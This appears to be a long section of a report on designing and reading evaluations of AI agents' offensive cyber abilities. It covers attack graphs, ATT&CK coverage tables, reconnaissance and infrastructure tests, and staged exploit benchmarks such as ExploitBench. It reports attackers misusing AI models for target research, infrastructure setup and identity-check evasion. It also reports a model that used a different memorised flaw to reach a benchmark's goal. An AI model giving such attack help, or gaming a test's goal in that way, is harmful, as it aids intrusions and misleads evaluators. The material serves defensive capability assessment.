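Early attack graphs grew fast because each node described the state of the whole network. Ten independent true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states, and twenty allow more than a million. Sheyner and colleagues' small network had 101 reachable states, and their software drew its graph in about five seconds. When they added two machines, four actions and more vulnerabilities, the network had 6,190 reachable states and the graph took two hours. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the same software on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph with ten million edges. The graph was so large partly because the software counted the same steps in a different order as a different path.

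Their solution was to give each fact its own node, as in the table above. With this method, an ordinary computer of the time could handle a thousand machines. The method is simplest when attackers never lose access they have gained, but AI agents sometimes do. In three runs by Tung and colleagues, a general-purpose agent using a September 2025 model lost its connection to the compromised machine eight times.

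The size of an attack graph is now a smaller obstacle than the information it requires. Each graph describes one network at one time. If the technician changes the password on the file server, the portal route disappears, and another wholesaler with the same portal may never have had that route. Phillips and Swiler's method needs the operating system, installed fixes, open services and connections of every device. An assessor has this information for a range but not for the thousands of companies that criminals might attack with a new model.

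If ten steps can each succeed or fail and may influence one another in any way, a full description takes 1,023 separate probabilities. Assuming the steps are independent cuts this to ten, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that attack graphs often need strong assumptions of this kind. Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees partly for these reasons, but one of their risk models still required 50 estimates from each expert. Phillips and Swiler expected such numbers to be rough, so they recommended looking at all the routes that are nearly as good as the best one.

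A phase list works better for comparing many models, checking whether a set of tests has gaps, or describing a threat to companies whose networks nobody has mapped. A graph is worth the work when the assessor has a particular network, such as a range, or when a claim that a model is safe depends on the model failing at one step. An assessor can also combine the two by keeping the phase list and drawing a small tree inside a phase, with the exploit, the purchase and the email as alternatives under Initial Access. This covers different ways of completing a phase but not routes that skip one. For example, the email route doesn't need the technician's password, so an assessor who required success in Credential Access would wrongly count that route as blocked.

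## Turning phases into test tasks and checking coverage

An assessor can use a list of phases or a graph to identify which steps to test. Each step then needs a task that an agent can attempt and a program can grade. The move from the wholesaler's portal server to its file server is a convenient example.

### Writing a task for one step

The assessor first sets the agent's starting access. Here the agent gets a command line on the portal server, under the web application's account and without administrator rights. The settings file containing the technician's password is in place, and the file server accepts connections from the portal server.

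The assessor also has to decide how much to tell the agent. The task is harder if the assessor mentions only that the network has a file server and leaves the agent to find the password. CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws, varies its difficulty this way, as Yan describes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. At the hardest level, the agent gets only a program's code. Easier levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of the crash it causes, and finally the fix.

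The task then needs a goal state, which should be a fact about the machines, not a list of actions. In this task, the goal state is that the agent has access to the payroll folder on the file server. CVE-Bench, another benchmark in Yan's review, accepts any of eight end states, such as an unauthorised administrator login or a changed database, because nobody can predict every form an exploit might take.

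Third, the specification should list the agent's tools and budget. For this task, a shell and the usual remote login programs are enough. In *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity*, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, sets simple limits of ten attempts per challenge, each on a fresh copy with at most 100 turns. The specification should also state the format in which the agent writes its commands. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote commands in XML than in JSON, two common text formats.

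Each combination of model and challenge also needs the same number of attempts. Anurin and colleagues counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded even once, but they ran some combinations 10 times and others up to 228 times. An agent that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 228.

For the automatic check, the assessor can use a flag, which is a random string placed in the payroll folder. Only the technician's account can read the string, and it changes before every run.

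Finally, the assessor has to prove that the task can be solved, usually with a reference solution, a script that starts with the same access and tools as the agent and retrieves the string. Without one, a score of zero may only mean that a firewall rule was wrong. CVE-Bench keeps a reference exploit for each target, and reproducing each vulnerability took between 5 and 24 hours of work. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package for building such tasks, also promotes checking that they are solvable. It uses two configuration files per task, one for the test and one for the machines, so an assessor can easily make a second version that differs only in whether the instructions contain the password. If the agent succeeds far more often with the password than without it, its main difficulty is finding credentials.

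A reference solution shows that the string can be reached, but there may be other routes the designers didn't intend. CyberGym guards against these by requiring the agent's input to crash the flawed version of a program but not the fixed one. The assessor of the file-server task could check for them by changing the technician's password on a copy of the network and letting the agent try again. If the agent still gets the string, it has another way in.

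### Tagging a task with techniques

The assessor tags the task with ATT&CK techniques to compare it with others. The tags can come from what the designer meant to test, the steps in the reference solution, or the agent's logged actions.

Suppose the designer wanted to test lateral movement and tagged the task Remote Services, ATT&CK's name for logging in to another machine through a service such as SSH. The reference solution reads the password from the settings file before it logs in, so it also uses Unsecured Credentials. In one run, the agent never opens the settings file. It guesses the password, which is the company's name followed by a year, and its log shows Brute Force and Remote Services. In another run, the agent gets in without a password through a flaw it finds in the file server's software, which ATT&CK calls Exploitation of Remote Services. Both runs earn the same point as the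 reference solution. An assessor who reported that point under Unsecured Credentials would credit the agent with a skill it did not use in either run.

The labels can disagree in a published benchmark as well. 3CB's list of challenges puts "sign", in which the agent creates a key and uses it to sign a program, under Defense Evasion. In the results, the same challenge has the technique number for Develop Capabilities, which ATT&CK places under Resource Development. Another challenge, "binpwn", is under Privilege Escalation in the list but has the number of a Credential Access technique in the results. Anurin and colleagues write that their challenges cover all 14 tactics in the ATT&CK version they used, but the labels in their list name only 13, leaving out Resource Development. The count reaches 14 if "sign" is classified by its technique number.

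Tags from logs are the best evidence of what a run tested, but somebody has to interpret the logs. *Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020), MITRE's training material on tagging written accounts of attacks, includes guidance on the biases of analysts and their sources. FAU, a German university, is studying how often practitioners tag the same behaviour differently, and its *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* tells participants that there are no strictly correct answers. Language models can do some of the reading. According to Yan, two models checked ExploitGym transcripts to see whether agents had exploited the intended flaw, and they agreed on 94% of 313 tasks. Both models could be wrong even when they agree, so a person should still read a sample.

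All three sets of tags are worth keeping. The designer's tags help with planning a suite, and the reference solution's tags show what the task allows an agent to demonstrate. Results should be based on the tags from the logs.

### Reading a coverage table

Suppose the assessor now runs three tasks ten times each. The first asks the agent to exploit the portal, the second is the file-server task, and the third is the whole attack, from the open internet to encrypted files. The table gives invented results. Its rows list the techniques from the reference solutions, and the attempts come from the logs.

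| Technique | Tasks with this tag | Runs of those tasks | Runs in which the agent tried it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 2 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Unsecured Credentials | 2 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Remote Services | 2 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Data Encrypted for Impact | 1 | 10 | 0 | None possible |

Counting coverage from the second column gives five techniques. That includes encryption, which the agent never tried because no run of the whole attack got that far, and exfiltration, where a single failed attempt is too little to test it properly. The count also leaves out Brute Force, which has no row in the table even though the agent used it successfully in three runs of the file-server task.

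Adding tags can even go together with testing less. Take one assessor who runs only the whole attack, which carries all five tags. In ten runs, the agent tries the portal exploit ten times, searches for credentials four times, logs in to the file server three times, attempts exfiltration once and never encrypts anything. A second assessor runs the portal task, the file-server task and a short encryption task that starts with full control of the file server. This suite has only four tags, but the agent tries each of the four techniques at least seven times. The first suite looks broader and yields less evidence about nearly every step. (It does test whether the agent can join the steps together, but the tags don't record that.)

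Another problem is that a tick beside a technique shows only that the agent managed one procedure under the conditions of one task, and procedures within a technique can differ greatly in difficulty. Reading a password from a plain settings file and finding one in thousands of lines of old commands both count as Unsecured Credentials. Irregular similarly notes that finding flaws in an unfamiliar web application differs greatly from attacking known software on a workstation. Task conditions matter too. In 3CB's test of deceptive email, the agent knows in advance that the target opens every link it receives. Success shows that the agent can set up a web address and record a visit, but not that it could persuade a suspicious sales clerk.

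Reporting the number of procedures separately from the number of techniques helps readers see how thoroughly a suite tests each technique. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), which tests how well AI agents find attacks in Windows logs, reports 106 attack procedures and 86 techniques. A suite with so few procedures per technique can't show much about how performance varies within a technique.

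Coverage counts also give a rare technique the same weight as a common one. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tagged the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 560 had used its Claude models to develop malware, while fewer than 12 had used them for remote services such as SSH. Weighting by prevalence would be better for some purposes, but it would give lateral movement very little weight, even though the 54 accounts that used Claude for it had higher average risk scores than the rest.

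The same data suggest that breadth is a poor measure of danger. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27). The account with the maximum score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, and Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the attackers' use of an AI agent to chain techniques together, for which ATT&CK has no entry. The risk score is Anthropic's own composite, and the data cover only accounts that it caught and could describe in enough detail. Still, if the number of techniques is a poor guide to the danger posed by real attackers, an assessor should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the number of tagged tasks.

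### Agreeing to help, knowing the answer and doing the work

Coverage figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because a technique may count as "covered" whether a model was asked to help with it, answer a question about it, or carry it out. Three early benchmarks show this range. The models they tested have long been superseded, but the benchmarks' designs are still instructive.

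*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models would help an attacker. Security specialists at Meta wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: an opening such as "As a researcher", a request, and a description of an attacker's behaviour. Software combined the fragments into 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories, and a language model reworded them for variety. The tested model answered each prompt three times. A program looked for refusals, and two further models judged whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. On 465 answers that people had checked by hand, 94% of those the procedure flagged as helpful really were (its precision), and it flagged 84% of the helpful answers (its recall).

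On average, the seven models complied with slightly more than half of the requests. They complied less often with requests about evasion and execution than with those about reconnaissance and discovery, which could more easily have an innocent purpose. These results concern willingness to help, but the scoring put refusals and useless answers in the same category, so a low score could come from a capable model that refused or a willing one that didn't know how. Nobody ran the attacks, and Bhatt and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the answers could be combined into a complete attack. The designers tagged requests by the phase they had in mind, and some tags are debatable. One sample fragment under Execution asks for code that "crawls websites to gather organizational information", which would fit better under Reconnaissance.

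Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* added a measure of how often models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) added tests of social engineering, assistance to human attackers and autonomous operations.

MITRE's OCCULT, a framework for testing offensive abilities, asks the designer to record more than a technique. Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024), in *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, an early presentation of the work, classify each test by the capability it concerns, by how an attacker would use the model (as an adviser, for example, or to help run an operation) and by how much reasoning it demands. They built three tests:

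- TACTL, a multiple-choice exam set in an attack scenario, with names and addresses that change so that models can't memorise the answers.
- A comparison with BloodHound, a tool that maps routes to administrator control in Windows networks. The model reads about 32,000 tokens of account data per query and tries to give the same answers as the tool to 12 queries.
- CyberLayer, a simulated network in which the model chooses from more than 60 actions. In one scenario it has to move from one machine to another, and the score is the number of actions it needs.

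The exam has by far the broadest coverage. The presentation lists all 14 tactics and 46 techniques and procedures for a single scenario. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* gives 44 techniques for 30 questions, so some questions must carry several tags. The CyberLayer scenario mostly tests lateral movement, but the model has to act, read the result and choose again, so it gives better evidence about that phase than a correct exam answer does, however many tags the question has. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of the exam questions correctly. This was a notable result for knowledge, but it didn't show how much of an intrusion the model could carry out.

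Every 3CB challenge tests whether an agent can carry out a task. The agent works through a terminal connected to one or more small simulated machines, and each challenge ends with a flag. Anurin and colleagues wrote 15 new challenges so that models could not have seen the solutions in training, and they kept four unpublished. They tested 14 models in 80 configurations. The best models of 2024 could scan a network, find a vulnerable service and exploit it, while smaller open models failed most challenges.

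Anurin and colleagues chose ATT&CK because other collections of challenges did not guarantee coverage. Their 15 challenges cover its tactics well but few of its techniques. The ATT&CK version they used had 637 entries (202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques), and with one tag each, 15 challenges can represent at most 2.4% of them. They call the set a sample and invite others to extend it. Such qualifications are easily lost. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, lists 3CB with the entry "COV 100% (15/15)", which would overstate coverage by a factor of more than forty if read as coverage of ATT&CK.

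### Checking a simulated attack against a threat report

Researchers can also check coverage in the other direction, starting from a real attack and moving to a test meant to reproduce it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, built a system for defenders who want to rehearse against known attackers. A language model reads a report on a past intrusion and a description of the test network, then writes a sequence of commands, each paired with an ATT&CK technique. MITRE's Caldera software runs the commands. When a command fails, the model gets the error message and up to three chances to fix the command. Choi and colleagues used 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, averaging more than 40 pages, and repeated the process five times for each combination of report and model.

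They give separate figures for three properties of these attack plans. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of their four models overall, the averages were:

| Property | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK conformance | Share of steps whose technique number exists in ATT&CK v15.1 | 94.9% |
| Execution success | Share of steps whose command ran successfully | 69.6% at first, 84.2% after repairs |
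| Fidelity: precision | Share of the plan's techniques that are also in the report | 74.0% |
| Fidelity: recall | Share of the report's techniques that are also in the plan | 52.5% |

The conformance figure is the highest but the least informative. A command that lists files would pass even if it were labelled with the number for data encryption, because the check only confirms that the number is in the catalogue.

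Execution success is more informative, but it also depends on what counts as success. Where the real action was impossible, the instructions allowed the model to use a "simulation stub", such as a command that prints a line of text, which could run successfully without attacking anything. Choi and colleagues also switched off the antivirus software, so the figure doesn't measure the ability to get past it. They report that the plans for all 11 reports reached the attacker's final goal, but their evidence was that a step with the right tactic and technique had run. A capability test would be more reliable if it checked the state of the machines, as in the file-server task, by looking for the stolen file on the attacker's server.

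Fidelity measures how closely the techniques in a plan match those in its source report. For one plan, based on a report about targeted phishing, 19 techniques matched, 2 appeared only in the plan and 35 only in the report. Precision, the share of the plan's techniques that were in the report, was therefore 19 out of 21, or about 90%. Recall, the share of the report's techniques that were in the plan, was 19 out of 54, or about 35%. The omissions included finding credentials in files, the step that takes the wholesaler's attackers from the portal server to the file server.

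Some behaviours counted as missing were actually in the plan. For example, the report listed creating a Windows service and using it to run a program as separate techniques, but the plan included both in one sequence under a single tag, which lowered recall.

Models can also rank differently on the three properties. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest execution success after repairs, 87.9%, but the lowest combined score for precision and recall. Its plans averaged 13 steps, against 27 for Claude's. A shorter plan leaves out more of the original attack but has fewer commands that can fail, so an assessor who looked only at execution success would have preferred the model that reproduced the reported attacks least faithfully.

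## Testing reconnaissance, target selection and attack infrastructure

The portal and file-server tasks give the agent its target, but the group that attacked the wholesaler first had to choose a victim and set up servers and accounts.

MITRE's *PRE Matrix* divides the preparation that attackers do outside the victim's environment into two ATT&CK tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. In August 2026 it listed 12 techniques for the first and nine for the second. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers gather facts about an organisation, its systems and its staff during Reconnaissance, then use them to plan their entry, decide what to go after once inside, and direct further research. In Resource Development, they create, buy or steal infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. MITRE's *Resource Development* gives examples such as internet domains for command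 and control and email accounts for phishing (sending deceptive messages to gain access). Some of this work also hides the attackers' identity, because investigators could quickly trace a group that ran the attack from its own office and paid for servers with its own credit card.

### Scanning a network and choosing a victim

Many tests include one part of this work, scanning a given network. The agent receives a range of addresses and finds out which machines respond and what software they run. A program can check its answers against the network's configuration.

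Choosing whom to attack is a different problem from reconnaissance. The group can learn from a scan that several hundred portals still run the old software, but not whether a plumbing wholesaler is more likely to pay than a dental clinic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* places target selection in the first of the campaign's six phases and reconnaissance in the second. ATT&CK is less helpful here because, as Guru and colleagues pointed out in June 2026, it did not yet capture an AI system's autonomous selection of targets.

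Attackers can also either choose a target and look for a weakness in it, or start with a weakness and look for organisations that have it. A spy agency that wants drone designs would take the first approach, starting with a few manufacturers. The criminals who attacked the wholesaler took the second. The first requires detailed research on one organisation, while the second requires sorting through many companies quickly, so an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

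### Why tests often leave these phases out

Rodriguez and colleagues include reconnaissance among the phases that researchers have studied too little. Much of this neglect has practical causes. An agent that researches a real company collects personal details about its employees, and one that scans other people's servers may break the law or disrupt a service. A live test of attack infrastructure would raise more serious problems, because the agent would have to open accounts with real providers under false names.

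Target selection also has no simple flag to show that an agent chose well. Nobody has a list of the best victims on the internet, and an assessor could check an agent's choices only by attacking the organisations it picked. The best target also depends on the attacker, since a company with valuable designs but no money would suit a spy but not a ransomware group. Cyber ranges avoid the problem by simulating a single organisation and naming it in the instructions, so the agent doesn't have to choose a target.

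Risk models can make reconnaissance look unimportant. Murray and colleagues treat it as nearly certain to succeed, even though the AI model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested solved only 11% of their reconnaissance challenges. The assumption and the test result don't necessarily conflict, because attackers can do their research without AI, and almost any criminal can find some company with an unpatched portal. But AI can barely raise the success rate of a step that already succeeds almost every time. If AI helps attackers find richer victims in less time, a risk model has to count that benefit in the number of attacks and the money from each one.

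### What AI providers have seen

Attackers use AI for parts of this work, according to reports from AI companies. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A North Korean group known for impersonating recruiters used Gemini to research security and defence companies, including their technical jobs and salaries.

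The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more detailed requests. Attackers asked models for the hierarchies of finance, security and human resources departments, and for large companies' relationships with other firms. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer a high-value target used, and asked for photographs of the person using it.

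AI has also helped attackers with infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI workflows researched and registered domains, then configured the servers that sent its phishing emails. In a separate case, a criminal's automated pipeline opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got past their identity checks and stored the accounts for later use. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. A setting that routed traffic through three devices suggested the group wanted to hide where its attacks came from.

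Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts they studied used AI for Develop Capabilities, one of the Resource Development techniques. Nearly all of these accounts were developing malware, so the figure is poor evidence about the use of AI to rent servers or open false accounts.

In the operations that Anthropic describes, people generally still set the targets, but the division of labour can be unclear. One Chinese-speaking group gave its reconnaissance workflow a set of sectors. The workflow searched for exposed systems, compared them with known vulnerabilities and used the results to expand the target list for the next round. It covered organisations around the world, but the operators limited their hands-on intrusions to victims in China. A French-speaking criminal started with leaked credentials instead of chosen sectors. He downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their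 code for credentials. That search and another for stolen access tokens provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches linked to him, so his victims were largely whoever had leaked a usable credential.

The providers could see only part of what happened. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct targeting result from one Chinese group's research on individuals, but the Chinese group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. Research into jobs and salaries also looks much like a real recruiter's work. Some attackers use another company's model, and in one case Google Threat Intelligence Group had to infer from the style of an exploit script that AI had helped to write it. Others mix their requests with those of legitimate customers. One activist in Anthropic's report did this for a month with customers' stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access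 to a model.

These reports are therefore good evidence that attackers want AI's help with preparation, but weaker evidence of how well AI does it. Google doesn't say, for example, whether the attacker ever identified the computer. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample. An assessor who wants to know how often an agent gets the research right needs a test with known answers.

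### Inventing the companies

The safest way to get known answers is to invent the targets. Suppose the assessor creates 200 fictional companies on a closed network with a simulated internet. Each has a website, staff profiles, job adverts, press releases and a few servers. The assessor first writes a fact sheet for each company, which serves as the answer key, and a language model can then turn it into ordinary-looking pages. The company names should not match real ones and should change between runs.

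To test detailed research on one company, the assessor can spread the answer over several pages. For example, the agent might have to name the person who administers the customer database when a staff profile gives only her job title and a press release mentions the database project she leads. To test target selection, the assessor has the agent rank all 200 companies. The assessor decides which of them have a vulnerable portal and confirms this by running a reference exploit against each one.

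The test also needs false leads. Some servers might still report an old version number after the owner has installed the fix. An old job advert might mention software that the company has since dropped. A few servers could be honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract and record attackers. Without false leads, an agent could do well by searching for a version number and accepting whatever it found. Even with them, an invented internet is likely to be tidier than the real one, where most pages are irrelevant and many are wrong. Adding thousands of irrelevant pages would help, but a high score would still probably overstate how well the agent would do on the real internet.

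Testing whether an agent can set up attack infrastructure requires simulated service providers, such as a domain registrar, a hosting company, an email service and a payment system. The agent has to obtain a server and a domain and connect them. A program can verify this by sending a message to the domain and checking whether it arrives at the server. The assessor can then have the simulated hosting company suspend the account and measure how long the agent takes to recover.

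To test whether the agent avoids attribution, the assessor can give it a fictional operator with a name, a home internet address and a payment card. After the run, an investigator receives only the records that the providers and the victim would hold, and tries to identify the operator. Real attackers often fail this kind of test. According to Anthropic, the criminal who searched the Android apps exposed the address of one of his own servers and several access tokens. Working fast can also make an attack harder to conceal. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attackers' tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces. An agent that sets up its servers in ten minutes but lets the investigator easily identify its operator should therefore not get full marks.

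Simulated providers are seriously limited because they contain only the fraud checks their designers thought of. Real providers change their checks when criminals learn to pass them. A good score would show that the agent can organise the work, but not that it could get an account at a real hosting company.

### Scoring a list of victims

Suppose 20 of the 200 fictional companies have a vulnerable portal. The agent names 25 companies, 15 of which are vulnerable. For comparison, the assessor runs a simple script that lists every company whose server reports the old version number. The script lists 50 companies, 18 of which are vulnerable.

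The table compares the two lists on time, precision and recall. The assessor gives each list to the same attacking agent to measure how useful the list is for the next phase. The agent picks companies from the list at random, and has a 50% chance of breaking into a vulnerable company and no chance of breaking into any other. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Agent's list | Script's list |
|---|---|---|
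| Time taken | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Precision | 15 of 25, or 60% | 18 of 50, or 36% |
| Recall | 15 of 20, or 75% | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Expected break-ins from 10 attempts | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected break-ins from trying the whole list once | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Which list is better depends on how many attempts the attackers can make. If they can make only ten, perhaps because each one risks exposing their servers, the agent's list gives them more victims. If attempts take almost no effort and carry almost no risk, the script's list is better despite its many mistakes, and it takes only five minutes to produce. An assessor who reported the agent's 60% precision without the script's results would miss this, and might credit the agent with uplift that criminals could already get from a simple program.

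The later phase can also put the score on a common scale. Ten attempts on companies picked at random from all 200 would produce 0.5 break-ins on average, because only one company in ten is vulnerable. Ten attempts from a perfect list would produce 5. The agent's list therefore achieves (3.0 − 0.5) ÷ (5 − 0.5), or about 56%, of the possible improvement over chance, and the script's list about 29%. The attacking agent has to stay the same throughout, since a stronger one would produce more break-ins from the same research.

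This calculation treats all victims as equally valuable. For a ransomware group, the assessor could instead assign each company a ransom it could pay and add up the expected payments. The agent might then beat the script even when attempts are free, if it noticed and left out companies close to bankruptcy.

The agent's ten mistakes are also worth examining. If eight were patched servers that still reported the old version, the agent probably relied on version numbers alone. If most were honeypots, it would have led the attackers to machines that record everything they do, which is worse than wasting an attempt.

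Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with people or ordinary tools, how much expertise its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. The assessor could time a human analyst ranking the same 200 companies, then give the agent 2,000 and check whether its precision holds. Preparation can already be fast in real attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used AI agents to break into a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials, all in less than six hours.

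## Testing exploit development in stages

The criminals can use a list of vulnerable companies only if they have an exploit. The software maker's fix for the portal helps them develop one, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Turning that knowledge into a reliable exploit still takes several stages, and an agent may complete the early ones but fail at the later ones.

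### From a fault to a dependable exploit

Suppose the portal lets builders upload photographs of the parts they need, and the flaw is in the component that reads the image files. A malformed image causes memory corruption by making the component write past the end of its own memory, over data that belongs to another part of the program.

The attacker first has to make an image that triggers the fault. This usually crashes the portal, which proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. An attacker who stopped here could knock the portal offline but couldn't steal anything.

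The attacker then triages the crash, working out what caused it and whether it offers any control over the program. Many crashes offer none, for instance because the program ran out of memory or shut itself down after detecting an error. If the attacker can influence what the image overwrites, they can try to build an exploit primitive, such as the ability to read or change any location in part of the program's memory.

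The attacker then has to get past the mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation moves the program's contents to new places in memory each time it starts, so the attacker needs an information leak, a way of making the program reveal a current address. Control-flow protection makes the program harder to divert by restricting which parts of its code it can jump to. A sandbox confines a component, so an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the program or the machine. An attacker who gets past every defence in the way can run code of their own choosing (code execution).

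Finally, the exploit has to be reliable. An exploit that works only one time in five will probably crash the wholesaler's portal, which may lead a technician to investigate.

An assessor can test each stage separately by giving the agent what the stage before it would have produced:

| Stage | What the agent receives | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the fault | The program and a description of the flaw | The input crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one |
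| Triage | Several inputs that cause crashes | The agent identifies each cause and the useful crashes |
| Building a primitive | A crashing input and its cause | The agent can read a random number hidden in memory |
| Defeating mitigations | A working primitive | The agent's own code runs with the defences on |
| Reliability | An exploit that has worked once | The share of successes over many fresh starts |

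Triage is the hardest of these to grade. The assessor can check a claimed cause by repairing that part of the code and seeing whether the crash disappears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using an agent for such a check in SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in the software that runs code on web pages. Usefulness is harder to check, because a crash that the answer key lists as useless may be one that nobody has found a use for yet. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, report cases in which experienced researchers expected much less from a flaw than an AI model achieved with it.

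### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's benchmark measures how far an agent gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no input that triggers a crash. It can submit any number of attempts within 300 turns. A grading program checks for 16 separate results, or flags, in five tiers, using random values that the agent can't know in advance.

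The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of three models reached each level in May 2026, counting the best result from three runs. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public at the time. Lee and Brumley put the last two rows in a single tier.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
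| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Builds a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Leaks addresses or gains memory access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Controls which instruction runs next | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Achieves code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have shown Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 and missed most of the difference between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes a similar point about earlier benchmarks, on which both models scored near the maximum.

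The levels also make a score of zero for sandbox escape easier to interpret. Opus 4.7 built a primitive inside the sandbox on 12 flaws but never escaped, which is fairly good evidence that the sandbox stopped it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, built no primitives, so its zero is not evidence of how well it can escape.

An agent can reach the levels out of order. In a Mythos Preview run that Lee and Brumley trace, the agent built its primitives before it produced a crash that counted. Some V8 flaws make the engine generate wrong code without crashing. An assessor who required a crash before testing for a primitive would miss exploits of this kind.

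Failed runs ended with widely varying amounts of the budget left, so Lee and Brumley think the weaker models did not simply run out of turns. When they added prompts urging models to submit their work and keep going, GPT-5.5 built primitives on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it got beyond the sandbox on only one instead of two. A lack of persistence seems to have held it back at the earlier stage but not at the later one. The same prompts cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's primitives from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical errors. The set-up around a model can therefore affect its stage scores considerably.

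### The rise from 78.5% to 100%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, both tested without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. For each flaw, OpenAI counts how many of the 16 flags the model earned across five attempts. If the model achieved code execution in any attempt, it gets all 16. The score is the average over the 41 flaws.

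Code execution is one of the flags, so Astra's score of 100% means it achieved code execution on every flaw at least once in five attempts. Sol's score of 78.5% doesn't show how many flaws it achieved code execution on, because a model that earned 12 or 13 flags on every flaw without ever running its own code would score about the same.

OpenAI also changed its scoring method and test software between the two releases. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI had earlier reported 73.5% for Sol and 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Someone who compared Sol's newer figure with Mythos 5's older one would wrongly conclude that Sol had caught up.

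Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, CVE-2023-6702, then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8 and used that instead. OpenAI cites this as a sign that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's perfect score. Mythos Preview had exploited CVE-2023-6702 with a method that worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits depended on luck. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he and the author of an earlier exploit had considered the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Both models ran their own code on this task, so the scoring rule gives both full marks.

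To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI built a new set of 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol had fewer limits on its work. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new test asks for code execution in official Chrome releases as well as in V8. OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow this, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

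### A crash, a primitive and code execution

CyberGym and ExploitGym test different stages of exploit development. CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects and mainly tests whether an agent can reproduce a crash. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the full set, with one attempt per flaw. It cautions against comparing this score with results in the original CyberGym paper, which used a subset of 300 flaws.

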